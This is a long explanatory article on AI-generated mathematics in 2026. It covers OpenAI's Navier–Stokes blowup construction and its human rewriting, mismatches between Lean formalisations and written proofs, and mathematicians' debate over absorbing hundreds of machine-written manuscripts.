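The pulses also get their energy from the shear. In the annulus the fluid rotates more slowly further out. A parcel with some extra rotation drifts outwards, where its rotation exceeds that of its new surroundings by even more, so it drifts further. An exponentially small outside force is enough to start this growth. Meanwhile the shear shortens the ripples' wavelength, and viscosity damps short waves most strongly, so each pulse eventually dies away. The proof can then cut off the pulse's faint beginning and end without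 a large error.

The first pulses cancel only the largest part of the residual. The proof removes the rest in cycles, each leaving a smaller residual than the last. Later corrections sometimes have to reduce the momentum carried by the pulses. Although this momentum depends on a square, which can't be negative, a correction can reduce it by slightly lowering a pulse's amplitude. For example, changing an amplitude from 10 to 9.9 lowers its square from 100 to 98.01, while changing it to 10.1 raises the square to 102.01. The square moves by about 2 in either direction, and the extra 0.01 becomes part of the next cycle's error.

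### How much of this was new

The use of ripples to supply a missing average is central to convex integration, a method that Camillo De Lellis and László Székelyhidi developed for the Euler equations. It starts with a flow that doesn't quite satisfy the equations, adds ripples whose average effect cancels the error, and treats the smaller error they leave with finer ripples, again and again. Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol used it to show that the Navier–Stokes equations can have more than one weak solution with the same starting flow. (A weak solution satisfies the equations only in an averaged sense and may be too rough to have ordinary derivatives.)

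Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, explain how OpenAI's construction differs from convex integration. In convex integration, the mathematician has wide freedom to choose the ripples and when they are active. OpenAI's pulses have to evolve as small disturbances of the vortex would, so they can supply only the combinations in the cone. The pulses are brief because shear amplifies them and viscosity then damps them. The resulting flow is also smooth at every moment before the singularity.

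The agents did not come up with the idea of using an outside force themselves, since OpenAI assigned statements C and D to some groups. The rumour was also a hint that a solution might be within reach. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already used a force to construct singularities for the Euler equations and, with Zheng, for a version of the Navier–Stokes equations with weaker viscosity. Alpöge and Buckmaster's results belong to the same line of research. OpenAI's section on previous work doesn't mention this research, although the agents could presumably have read the published papers.

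The mechanism, however, does look different. In the earlier constructions, as Lei and Ren describe them, each layer of ripples amplifies a finer one. In OpenAI's construction, one vortex produces the singularity, and the ripples supply the momentum it lacks. OpenAI's paper also cites earlier work on waves carried along by a flow, viscous waves in a shear and the instability of rotating fluids. As with the unit distance proof, most of the novelty seems to be in combining existing tools. The agents had to shape a vortex so that its own shear could produce exactly the pulses it needed.

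### Rewriting the proof

Like Maynard, other mathematicians found the proof hard to learn from in September. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who had worked on the AlphaEvolve experiments, told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans" but could help the field after serious rewriting. Buckmaster called the paper terribly written, and said his own hurried papers with Alpöge were not very well written either.

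OpenAI's paper does present its main idea early, though, with a physical description of the vortex and the pulses followed by an outline of about 18 pages. Gómez-Serrano complained that readers can't tell which parts are important, which are routine and how the ideas connect. That is a serious problem in the roughly 140 pages of detailed argument after the outline.

A reader from outside the field could already check part of the construction. Ramani Duraiswami, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, read the paper on 12 September and recognised a flow similar to one he had studied in 1998 with Nail Gumerov. He then spent four days computing the core with Claude Fable 5.1. He found that a core whose upper and lower halves mirror each other cannot meet the conditions for joining it to the outer flow. This agrees with OpenAI's paper, which uses a slightly lopsided core. A lopsided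 core he computed met the conditions to within 0.2 per cent.

None of Duraiswami's smooth profiles satisfied the cone condition, which fits with OpenAI's need to add a fine radial wave. He did not attempt the pulses. He also worked out that no real fluid would get close to the singularity, because long before that point a liquid would form vapour bubbles and a gas would compress.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai rewrote the proof in full. Part I, which appeared in September, constructs the vortex, and Part II, from November, adds the pulses. They describe their work as a readable and accessible account of OpenAI's proof and, in both parts, claim no original mathematical contribution. Their version is considerably longer than the original, with about 180 pages in Part I and more than 100 in Part II.

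In Part I, Lei and Ren divide the radius into intervals, each with a purpose, such as leaving the core, switching off the vertical flow or joining the outer flow. They also explain how the pieces determine one another. The pressure on the axis depends on how fast the fluid rotates at every radius, because pressure keeps all the fluid on its circular path. They therefore fix the outer flow first, then calculate the pressure on the axis, and only then solve for the core. Five integrals over the radius, called moments, determine how the inner flow affects the outer flow. If the new core changes these moments, adding a few small bumps to the velocity can restore them and leave the outer flow unchanged.

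Their main addition is a linear model of the core, which explains why OpenAI's choices work. The pulses grow only if a quantity κ is greater than 2. If the vertical velocity doesn't vary with the radius r, the rotation rate near a given radius is proportional to 1/r^κ, so a larger κ means that rotation slows more quickly further out. At κ = 2, a parcel of fluid that moves outwards without friction matches the rotation of its new surroundings. Above 2, it rotates faster than its surroundings and keeps moving outwards, and this instability makes the pulses grow. Variation in the vertical velocity with radius raises κ further.

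The true equations for the core are nonlinear and hard to solve, so Lei and Ren first study simpler linear ones. In the linear model, κ is greater than 3 at the edge of the core. They then prove that the difference between the model and the true equations is small enough to keep κ at 5/2 or more. The model also explains why the rotation near the axis should be weak and vary with height, and why the vertical speed on the axis can be as simple as 4Z + j. Here Z is the height measured on the core's own scale, and j is the slight upward bias that makes the core lopsided.

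Part II makes two changes to how the errors are corrected. Lei and Ren's first pulses match all of the missing momentum, whereas OpenAI's match only the leading part. Lei and Ren also recalculate the pressure once per cycle instead of after every correction.

They also separate the two halves of the proof, which may be more useful than either change. Part II begins with a list of six properties of the vortex and uses nothing else from Part I. A reader can check each half on its own, and the pulses would work on any other vortex with those six properties.

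Lei and Ren have explained what the parts of the proof are for, but much of Part I still reads like engineering. For example, one interval is there for "waiting", and its length is adjusted until one of the moments has the required value. Lei and Ren don't give a simpler reason why a suitable vortex should exist.

### Why this construction needs its force

Peter Constantin, Mihaela Ignatova and Vicol used the proof for new mathematics before the rewriting was complete. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), they asked whether one could remove the force from a construction like OpenAI's. They assumed two features of that construction: limits on how fast the velocity, averaged around the axis, and its derivatives grow, and pulses that stay out of a small ball around the centre, where the flow is exactly symmetric about the axis.

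Their theorem concerns forces that are analytic in space, which means that a power series around each point reproduces the force nearby. A force of zero is analytic. The proof has two parts:

- If the force is analytic, a classical theorem implies that the velocity is analytic in space at every moment before the singularity. Now rotate the whole flow about its axis. The rotated flow agrees with the original in the small ball, and two analytic functions that agree on a ball agree everywhere. The whole flow must therefore be symmetric about the axis, which leaves no room for pulses.
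- A symmetric flow with the assumed limits can't become singular. To prove this, Constantin and colleagues zoom in on the supposed singularity, using different scales along the axis and across it. In the limit, all local spinning of the fluid in vertical planes through the axis disappears. This leaves too little stretching of the flow to produce a singularity.

The force in OpenAI's construction therefore can't be zero, or even analytic, near the singular point. A flow that forms a singularity without a force would have to break at least one of the two assumptions. This partly answers Scientific American's question of whether the proof could be extended to the problem without a force. Constantin and colleagues do not claim to have verified OpenAI's proof, and their theorem doesn't depend on it being correct.

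### Acceptance, the prize and the four levels

By 22 September, mathematicians generally accepted the theorem, mainly because the Lean version had compiled, though compiling does not show that the Lean version matches the paper. Duraiswami noted on 12 September that no refereed independent verification existed. Lei and Ren's two papers have since given specialists a complete written argument to check.

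The Clay Institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* Even if a journal had published the proof on the day of its release, the institute could not have considered a prize before September 2028. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

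On the four-level scale, the theorem was "checked" when OpenAI released it. It became "followed" when Lei and Ren wrote out both halves in full. It is also partly "explained", because people can state the main idea and what most of the parts do, although only specialists are likely to get through the 280 pages of detail.

It has barely reached "reused". Constantin and colleagues used the shape of OpenAI's flow to prove that similar flows need a force, but did not build anything with the pulses. The evidence would be stronger if people used such pulses to construct a new singularity, perhaps for a different equation or around a different vortex with Lei and Ren's six properties.

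## What a formal check guarantees about the written proof

The Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof compiled, which means Lean accepted all of it. On 6 October, *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean version differs from the written paper. Lean had checked a proof of the theorem but not every argument in the paper.

### What compiling settles

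Turning written mathematics into Lean raises three separate questions:

- Does the formal statement say what its author meant?
- Does the formal proof establish the formal statement?
- Does the written proof match the formal one?

If the Lean files compile and contain no extra axioms and no "sorry", a keyword that lets Lean skip a step, then the formal proof establishes the formal statement. Compiling doesn't show what that statement means or whether the written proof is right.

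One missing condition can change the meaning of a statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". A Lean version has to add that the set is not empty, a condition authors often leave unstated. Without it the statement is false, because an empty set has no point where the maximum could occur, but Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19 per cent of the formalisations from a leading AI system changed the meaning.

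Benchmarks such as *MathAtlas* (2026) count a formal statement as correct only if it compiles and has the same meaning as the original. Automated checks of meaning usually give one verdict for a whole statement. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether programs can find which phrase was formalized incorrectly, using 460 items annotated with nearly 5,000 links between written phrases and pieces of Lean code.

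People can also disagree about what a correct formal statement establishes. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists mathematically, which is part of another Clay problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post by a fierce critic, argues that the Lean code proves only a weak kind of existence that the official problem explicitly excludes. If so, the announcement could be misleading even if the Lean proof has no errors.

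Checking the meaning of a single theorem is manageable because people only have to read its statement and the definitions behind it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem but objects to the paper.

### A wrong proof that became a right one

Bastounis and colleagues start with a school-level theorem. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. Then p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this "proof" and asked it to write the argument in Lean:

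p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0, since both factors are nonnegative

The factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, but p(0) = 1. Its factor x − 1 is also negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1. Astra's Lean proof used the correct factorisation and compiled. Anyone who took the compiled proof as confirmation of the written one would still believe the wrong factorisation.

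In their other example, the written proof is correct. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and a symmetric matrix stays the same when reflected across its diagonal. The theorem is that if A is symmetric, the trace of A² is at least 0. The written proof changes coordinates so that only the diagonal entries, the eigenvalues, are non-zero. The trace of A² is then the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues. Astra's Lean proof keeps the original coordinates and uses the symmetry of A to show that the trace of A² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A.

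For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the written proof gives 9 + 1 = 10. The Lean proof gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both are good proofs, but the Lean proof would have compiled even if the written one had contained a mistake about eigenvalues.

The way models produce Lean proofs explains both results. A model drafts a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. No step compares the two proofs. If the written proof is wrong, the model can get a Lean proof accepted only by departing from it. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to check the translation and compare it with the original written proof.

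### Two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

One mismatch concerns a lemma about functions F that repeat in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. The proof has to find a function φ whose rate of change in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1) is F. The paper claims that the first m derivatives of φ are under control if the first m + 4 derivatives of F are:

‖φ‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

The closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5.

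These numbers come from writing F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Apart from a constant factor, finding φ means dividing the size of each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, which can be close to zero. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.029, so that wave becomes about 34 times larger. The paper shows that the division enlarges a wave by at most a constant times |k|, the length of k. Each additional derivative of F that is under control makes the waves shrink faster as |k| grows, by one more power of |k|. If there are m + 4 such powers, the derivatives of φ use up m and the division uses up one, which leaves three. Three are enough because the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all pairs k is finite. The Lean proof relies on a general-purpose result that needs four powers left over, so it has to start with m + 5.

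This mismatch looks harmless, because the functions have derivatives of every order, the Lean proof works with m + 5, and the short calculation above supports the m + 4 in the paper's estimate. But the Lean proof does not establish that estimate.

The other mismatch goes further. It occurs in a lemma showing that two solutions to the constructed problem must have the same velocity, presumably to rule out a second solution that stays smooth. Let w be the difference between the two velocities and π the difference between the two pressures. The proof needs to limit a quantity that measures how π and w interact near the edge of a large ball of radius R. The two versions give different limits:

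| Version | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Paper | (C/R) · [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)] |
| Lean | C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)] |

Here B measures the size of w in and around the ball, A measures how sharply w varies there, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on R. The paper's estimate uses only B. A bound on A gives a bound on B, but not the other way round, so the paper's estimate doesn't follow from the Lean estimate.

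The arguments also differ. The pressure depends on the velocity through operators called Riesz transforms, and both proofs must limit how much these operators can enlarge a function. The paper measures a function's size by averaging the 3/2 power of its values, and cites a published theorem for that case. The Lean proof averages squares instead, which is much easier because a Riesz transform never makes any single wave larger. But switching to squares requires an extra derivative of w, which brings in A.

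According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to find the discrepancy. They also asked GPT-6 Astra, which had written the Lean version, about each estimate, and both times it described the mismatch in just over three minutes. AI may therefore make such comparisons much faster, although the researchers had told Astra which passage to look at and what they suspected, and they still checked the details by hand.

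Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, and Hindustan Times adds that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is plausible, but it would mean that the formal check of one proof doesn't verify the other. The two estimates are also a small sample of a 166-page paper. They show that the Lean version isn't a step-by-step translation, but not that it reaches the singularity by a different route.

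### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translation in general. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one, p. The textbook defines n as the smallest natural number (counting from 0) for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

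The remark is trivial if some n gives an equation with no solution. If every n gives an equation with a solution, then r doesn't exist and the remark refers to nothing. The researchers think a faithful translator must then refuse to translate it.

Compiling doesn't reveal the problem. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution (n, 0) for every n, so r doesn't exist. A Lean version still compiles because Lean's function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. This gives n = 0 and r = 1, and (1 + 1)² does equal 1 + 2 + 1.

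Even a cleverer translator could not always tell whether r exists. The halting problem asks whether a given program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this in every case. For any program, there is a polynomial with nine unknowns such that the equation for n has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. So r exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

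Suppose we had a magic device that solved the halting problem. We could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and if the program runs forever on one of them, we would eventually find it. But if the program stops on every input, we would keep testing and never get an answer. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method using the device works in every case either. More complicated definitions of n give even harder problems, and there is no limit to how hard they can get.

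This theorem has little bearing on ordinary papers. It rules out a translator that always gives the right answer for every polynomial in an infinite list, but not one that sometimes returns "don't know". All the difficulty comes from a contrived definition, whereas careful authors prove that an object exists before they use it. A translator could also add the existence of n as an explicit assumption, which arguably preserves what the author wrote, including the gap. And the theorem doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, neither of which involves an undefined object.

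In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta reported in its paper that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, could not find one formalised statement in that book without a fatal error. Another user, Brian Nugent, found that the algebraic geometry translation had succeeded only on results already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mostly with other AI systems. These are forum comments on individual books, not an audit of all 26, but they suggest that AI checkers can miss very basic errors.

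### Studying an argument that nobody has checked

The proof that Lean checks may differ from the one in the paper. Readers who try to follow and explain the written proof may then be studying an argument that nobody has checked. In September, Gregory Eyink of Johns Hopkins University told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the Navier–Stokes proof, "certainly not on the human side".

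This makes Lei and Ren's rewriting more valuable, because it tested the written argument in a way that the Lean version could not. Comparing a paper with its Lean version will become harder as formal proofs get longer. Anthropic's recent formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is 13 million lines long.

### Sphere packing, where people already understood the proof

AI formalisation has worked better for a famous human proof. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest way to pack equal balls in eight-dimensional space is to centre them on a regular pattern called the E₈ lattice. The balls then fill π⁴/384, or about 25 per cent, of the space. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown in 2003 that any function with certain properties gives an upper limit on the density. Viazovska constructed a function for which this limit equals the density of the E₈ packing.

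Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) describe in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* how they and Viazovska formalised the proof. They began in 2024 and wrote about 20,000 lines of Lean and a blueprint, a plan that splits the proof into small steps. In February 2026 Gauss, an AI system from the start-up Math, Inc., finished the formalisation in five days. This brought the code to 80,000 lines, later cut to 60,000.

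People had written the definitions and the final statement before Gauss took over, so it is fairly easy to check that the statement means what it should. The team is still investigating how closely Gauss's code follows the intended proof. The blueprint already departs from Viazovska's paper by using Seewoo Lee's later argument for two key inequalities. But a mismatch matters less here than in the Navier–Stokes case, since mathematicians had accepted Viazovska's proof long before the project began. Avigad's *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) explains that nobody doubted the result. The participants wanted to understand it better and build a library for future work.

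The team learnt much of this from their own part of the project. Viazovska's function is a sum of integrals along paths in the complex plane, and her paper doesn't specify the paths because the choice makes no difference. The team had to specify them in Lean, and chose paths with right-angled corners because Mathlib already had the necessary theorem for rectangles. They also had to find a non-standard proof of a standard result about modular forms, and wrote a new Lean tool for arithmetic with complex numbers.

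Gauss supplied the difficult steps that were still missing, including one in which a path touches the real line, where the functions are not defined. It also proved a general theorem about modular forms that the main result didn't need. But its code was hard to reuse. Some proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others established facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. Hariharan and colleagues found that generating the proof was easier than tidying it up.

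Avigad stresses that Gauss also depended on almost two years of human planning. For Viazovska's related proof in 24 dimensions, Math, Inc. gave Gauss only the paper, and Gauss produced about 120,000 lines of Lean, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*. The same article mentions that the company's systems can detect and correct minor errors in papers. A correction helps readers only if someone tells them about it and fixes the written proof.

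## Turning many machine proofs into shared knowledge

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren took until November to rewrite one OpenAI proof from September. Meanwhile, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts. Mathematicians had no established way to absorb so many results at once, and they still disagree about who should do the work and how much of it machines could take over.

### What proof digestion involves

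Seven weeks before the release, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, had warned that AI-generated proofs would pile up faster than people could absorb them. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and keeps adding what it leaves out. Some solutions will be wrong, so somebody has to verify them. A verified proof may be unreadable, so somebody has to explain it. Even a readable proof contributes little until other mathematicians accept it and use it in their own work. Tao's name for the work that follows verification is proof digestion, and he lists four tasks:

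- **Exposition.** Somebody writes up the argument so that readers can find the main idea, see which parts are new and decide whether the rest is worth their time.
- **Refereeing.** Experts read the proof critically, usually without pay and with little credit.
- **Publication.** Editors accept the result on behalf of the community.
- **Canonicalisation.** Over the years, mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, connect it to neighbouring results and put it in textbooks.

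*The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) uses a sum for a similar purpose, and it is small enough to illustrate the last task. The numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. A computer can confirm this with 99 additions, but they don't explain why the total is 5,050. For a better proof, we can write the numbers in a row and write them again underneath in reverse order. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so the two rows together make 10,100, and one row makes half of that, 5,050.

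To canonicalise this proof, we identify what it needs, which is only that each step to the right raises the upper number by as much as it lowers the lower one. The method therefore works for any evenly spaced list. For example, 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 + 19 is half of 5 × 22, which is 55. The original sum is also related to a problem that looks quite different. If 101 people arrive at a party one by one and each shakes hands with everyone already there, the number of handshakes is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 100. That is also the number of pairs among 101 people, 101 × 100 / 2 = 5,050.

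Tao considers canonicalisation the slowest and most valuable stage. He points out that AI tools depend on it too, because they learn from theories people have already digested. Collas (2026) writes in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that, according to practitioners, training on published papers and online forums gave disappointing results, and AI companies had to commission new texts from mathematicians. If so, these companies have their own reason to want people to digest the proofs their tools produce.

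### 722 manuscripts in one day

The manuscripts came from the unreleased model that had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, which can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. Ten thousand agents had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, but most of the new results each came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

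The Indian Express reported that 300 of the main results, about 42 per cent, had a Lean proof within a week. Verification used to be one of the slowest stages. Thomas Hales spent years trying to get referees to certify his proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of balls in ordinary space, and formalising it then took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A Lean proof may still differ from the written one, and all four digestion tasks remain to be done after it is finished.

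The other 58 per cent depend on human readers until somebody formalises them. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others used. OpenAI revised another 14, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected claims, and one updated an old citation. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks that some of the proofs Lean has not checked will contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

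There seems to be no public count of how many manuscripts outside experts have read, rewritten or used. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) reports that by late November mathematicians had started seminars on individual results, written their own expositions and looked for generalisations.

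The second First Proof test needed thirty experts to referee 39 AI solutions. At that rate, refereeing the 719 remaining manuscripts would take about 550 experts. This rough estimate is probably too low, because the First Proof problems already had human solutions that referees could compare with, and refereeing is only one of the four tasks. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, objected in The Indian Express to leaving researchers with the "unpaid labour" of checking a flood of texts that may not have been written for people.

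### The joint statement and the advisory group

Mathematicians had complained about OpenAI's methods before. In a joint statement, more than 8,000 signatories accused the company of rushing out its Navier–Stokes result without writing it up properly or citing earlier work. Later in September, OpenAI said its model had solved more than 100 open problems but didn't say which.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, published recommendations on 29 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* calls the group independent but says that OpenAI formed it. The group asked AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing power they used, and not to turn breakthroughs into marketing.

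OpenAI followed some of this advice in October, publishing estimates of the computing power used and the number of problems attempted, but not the prompts or the model's name. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the group has not endorsed the results. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Such a list would help people understand the model's methods by showing where they stop working.

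The Association for Human Mathematics called the October release a display of power, not scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release marked the start of a new era and mattered more than the Navier–Stokes solution.

### Kakeya, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a withheld proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. The first is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a needle of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but under the conjecture it must still have the full dimension of the space around it. People had proved this in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claims a proof for any number of dimensions.

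The second is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about SAT problems with at most three parts in each clause. If the hypothesis is true, there is a fixed number c greater than 1 such that every algorithm needs at least about cⁿ steps on the hardest of these problems with n variables. If it were disproved, the number of steps could still grow very fast, but computer scientists would have to reconsider the arguments in which they used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard.

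OpenAI released the model's output for both results so that experts could start working on it. It did not release the output for the third result, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory exists. Hindustan Times reported soon after 29 October that a committee of five physicists still held the proof and wanted to be convinced it was correct before making it public. Waiting avoids the kind of hasty withdrawal that followed the October release, but while the proof stays private, nobody outside the committee can study it or look for mistakes.

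On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved an even more famous conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, and released about 17 million lines of Lean code. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, have real part exactly 1/2. The zeta function carries information about how the prime numbers are distributed. Hadari and Koberda report that two organisations behind Lean and its library, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, certified a day later that the code proves the standard statement. They observe that mathematicians could then say why they accepted the theorem, but that working out why the argument succeeds was a separate task.

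The new theorem also superseded one of the main claims in the October release, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies that there are no zeros with real part above 1/2, so the weaker claim follows immediately and only its method may still be worth studying. OpenAI had used human editors to make the earlier manuscript more readable. When machines produce results this quickly, a person may spend weeks explaining a theorem that is soon superseded by a stronger one.

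### Does solving problems faster do harm?

In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao argued that continuing to optimise problem-solving alone is now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He explained his reasoning in an August essay. Mathematicians also want to develop theories, train students and understand the world. In the past, solving a hard problem usually advanced all these goals, because it took new techniques and a community of people who learnt them, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of progress. But a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it directly (Goodhart's law), and a machine can solve a problem without producing the techniques or the community.

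Tao compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the landscape but are not the destination. He thinks failed attempts can teach more than the solution itself, and that solving a problem too early may prevent people from finding other ideas along the way. The Equational Theories Project is a small example, since its theory of unique factorisation would probably not exist if a program had found the finite counterexamples first.

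A machine solution can also lead to new research on a problem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that the company's disproof of the unit distance conjecture has already inspired further work, and Will Sawin's much stronger bound supports this. But leading experts quickly rewrote that proof, and most of the 722 manuscripts will not get such attention.

András Juhász, who helped discover the knot theorem, takes a different view from Tao in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He admits that he fears for his job, but argues that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics, and should not preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. He wants to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. Tao and Juhász both value understanding, but they differ on whether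 people can learn from a finished proof what they would have learnt by searching for it. The answer probably varies from problem to problem.

The mathematician David Bessis is worried because he expects formalised mathematics to split into two layers, one that people can understand and one of verified results whose proofs nobody has ever understood. He argues that AI-written Lean proofs rarely contain abstractions that people can use, and that mathematicians get little reward for explaining existing proofs. He thinks they should stop treating new theorems as the basis for professional recognition.

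Henry Cohn, whose work with Noam Elkies prepared the way for Viazovska's sphere packing proof, gives one reason why a verified but unintelligible layer would be a problem even if its theorems are true. He argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn 2026) that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to ask. (Programmers speak of technical debt when a shortcut creates work for later.) Someone who knows only that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 has no particular reason to ask about 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 + 19, but someone who knows the two-row proof can see that the same method should work.

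Mathematicians would still have plenty to do even if a library contained a proof of every theorem. The library might have separate entries for the sum of the whole numbers up to 100, up to 101, and so on for a million entries, all correct. Somebody would still have to notice that a single formula replaces them all and decide that it belongs in a textbook. As Hadari and Koberda summarise his view, Daniel Litt sees a related change for universities and journals, which have long treated mathematical writing as a sign of both progress and the writer's expertise and now have to separate the two. He cares more about cultivating human understanding than about keeping the present system of publication.

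Bessis's unintelligible layer might also be temporary. If nobody understands a proof in 2026, a better system could still explain it in 2028. So how serious the problem is depends on whether machines can learn to write good explanations.

### Can machines explain their own proofs?

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better exposition and citations in future releases. Readers disagree about how well the October manuscripts are written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of them as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of the colleague's favourite problems. Hadari and Koberda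 found sophisticated explanations and unexpected connections in many of the manuscripts.

These readers looked at different papers, so they may all be right. Tao makes broadly the same criticism as the First Proof referees, that AI-written mathematics gives too much detail on trivial steps and too little on new ones. He adds that it tends to leave out the overview that would help a reader decide whether to continue, although its spelling and grammar are nearly perfect.

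Better training may correct these faults, and Tao expects AI tools to improve considerably if their abilities keep growing. But he warns that exposition can also be over-optimised. In a paper by a person, the hard parts are usually marked by signs such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which tell readers where to slow down. If a model polishes everything until the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, the proof becomes pleasant to read but difficult to learn from. As a young man, Tao wrote frustrated notes all over a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain. He learnt how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and later sought them out.

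A polished text can leave out the reason for a step, as the sum from 1 to 100 shows. One might first try writing the numbers once and pairing them from the outside in, 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on. That works for 100 numbers, but with 101 the middle number has no partner. Writing the list twice, in two rows, avoids the problem. A polished version would start with the two rows, but an author who mentions the failed attempt teaches the reader why the second row is there.

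Machines could in principle report their failed attempts too. But Tao complains that current tools reveal little about how they solve problems, especially commercial models whose inner workings are secret. OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families, which helps only a little.

Tao's warning is plausible, but it rests on experience rather than an experiment. Bourgain's papers also helped an exceptionally determined reader, and other students may have given up. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers learn more from a human exposition of a proof than from a machine-written one. A useful test would ask readers to use the idea, such as by stating it in their own words or applying it to a new problem. Asking only whether the text was clear would favor the smoothness that worries Tao.

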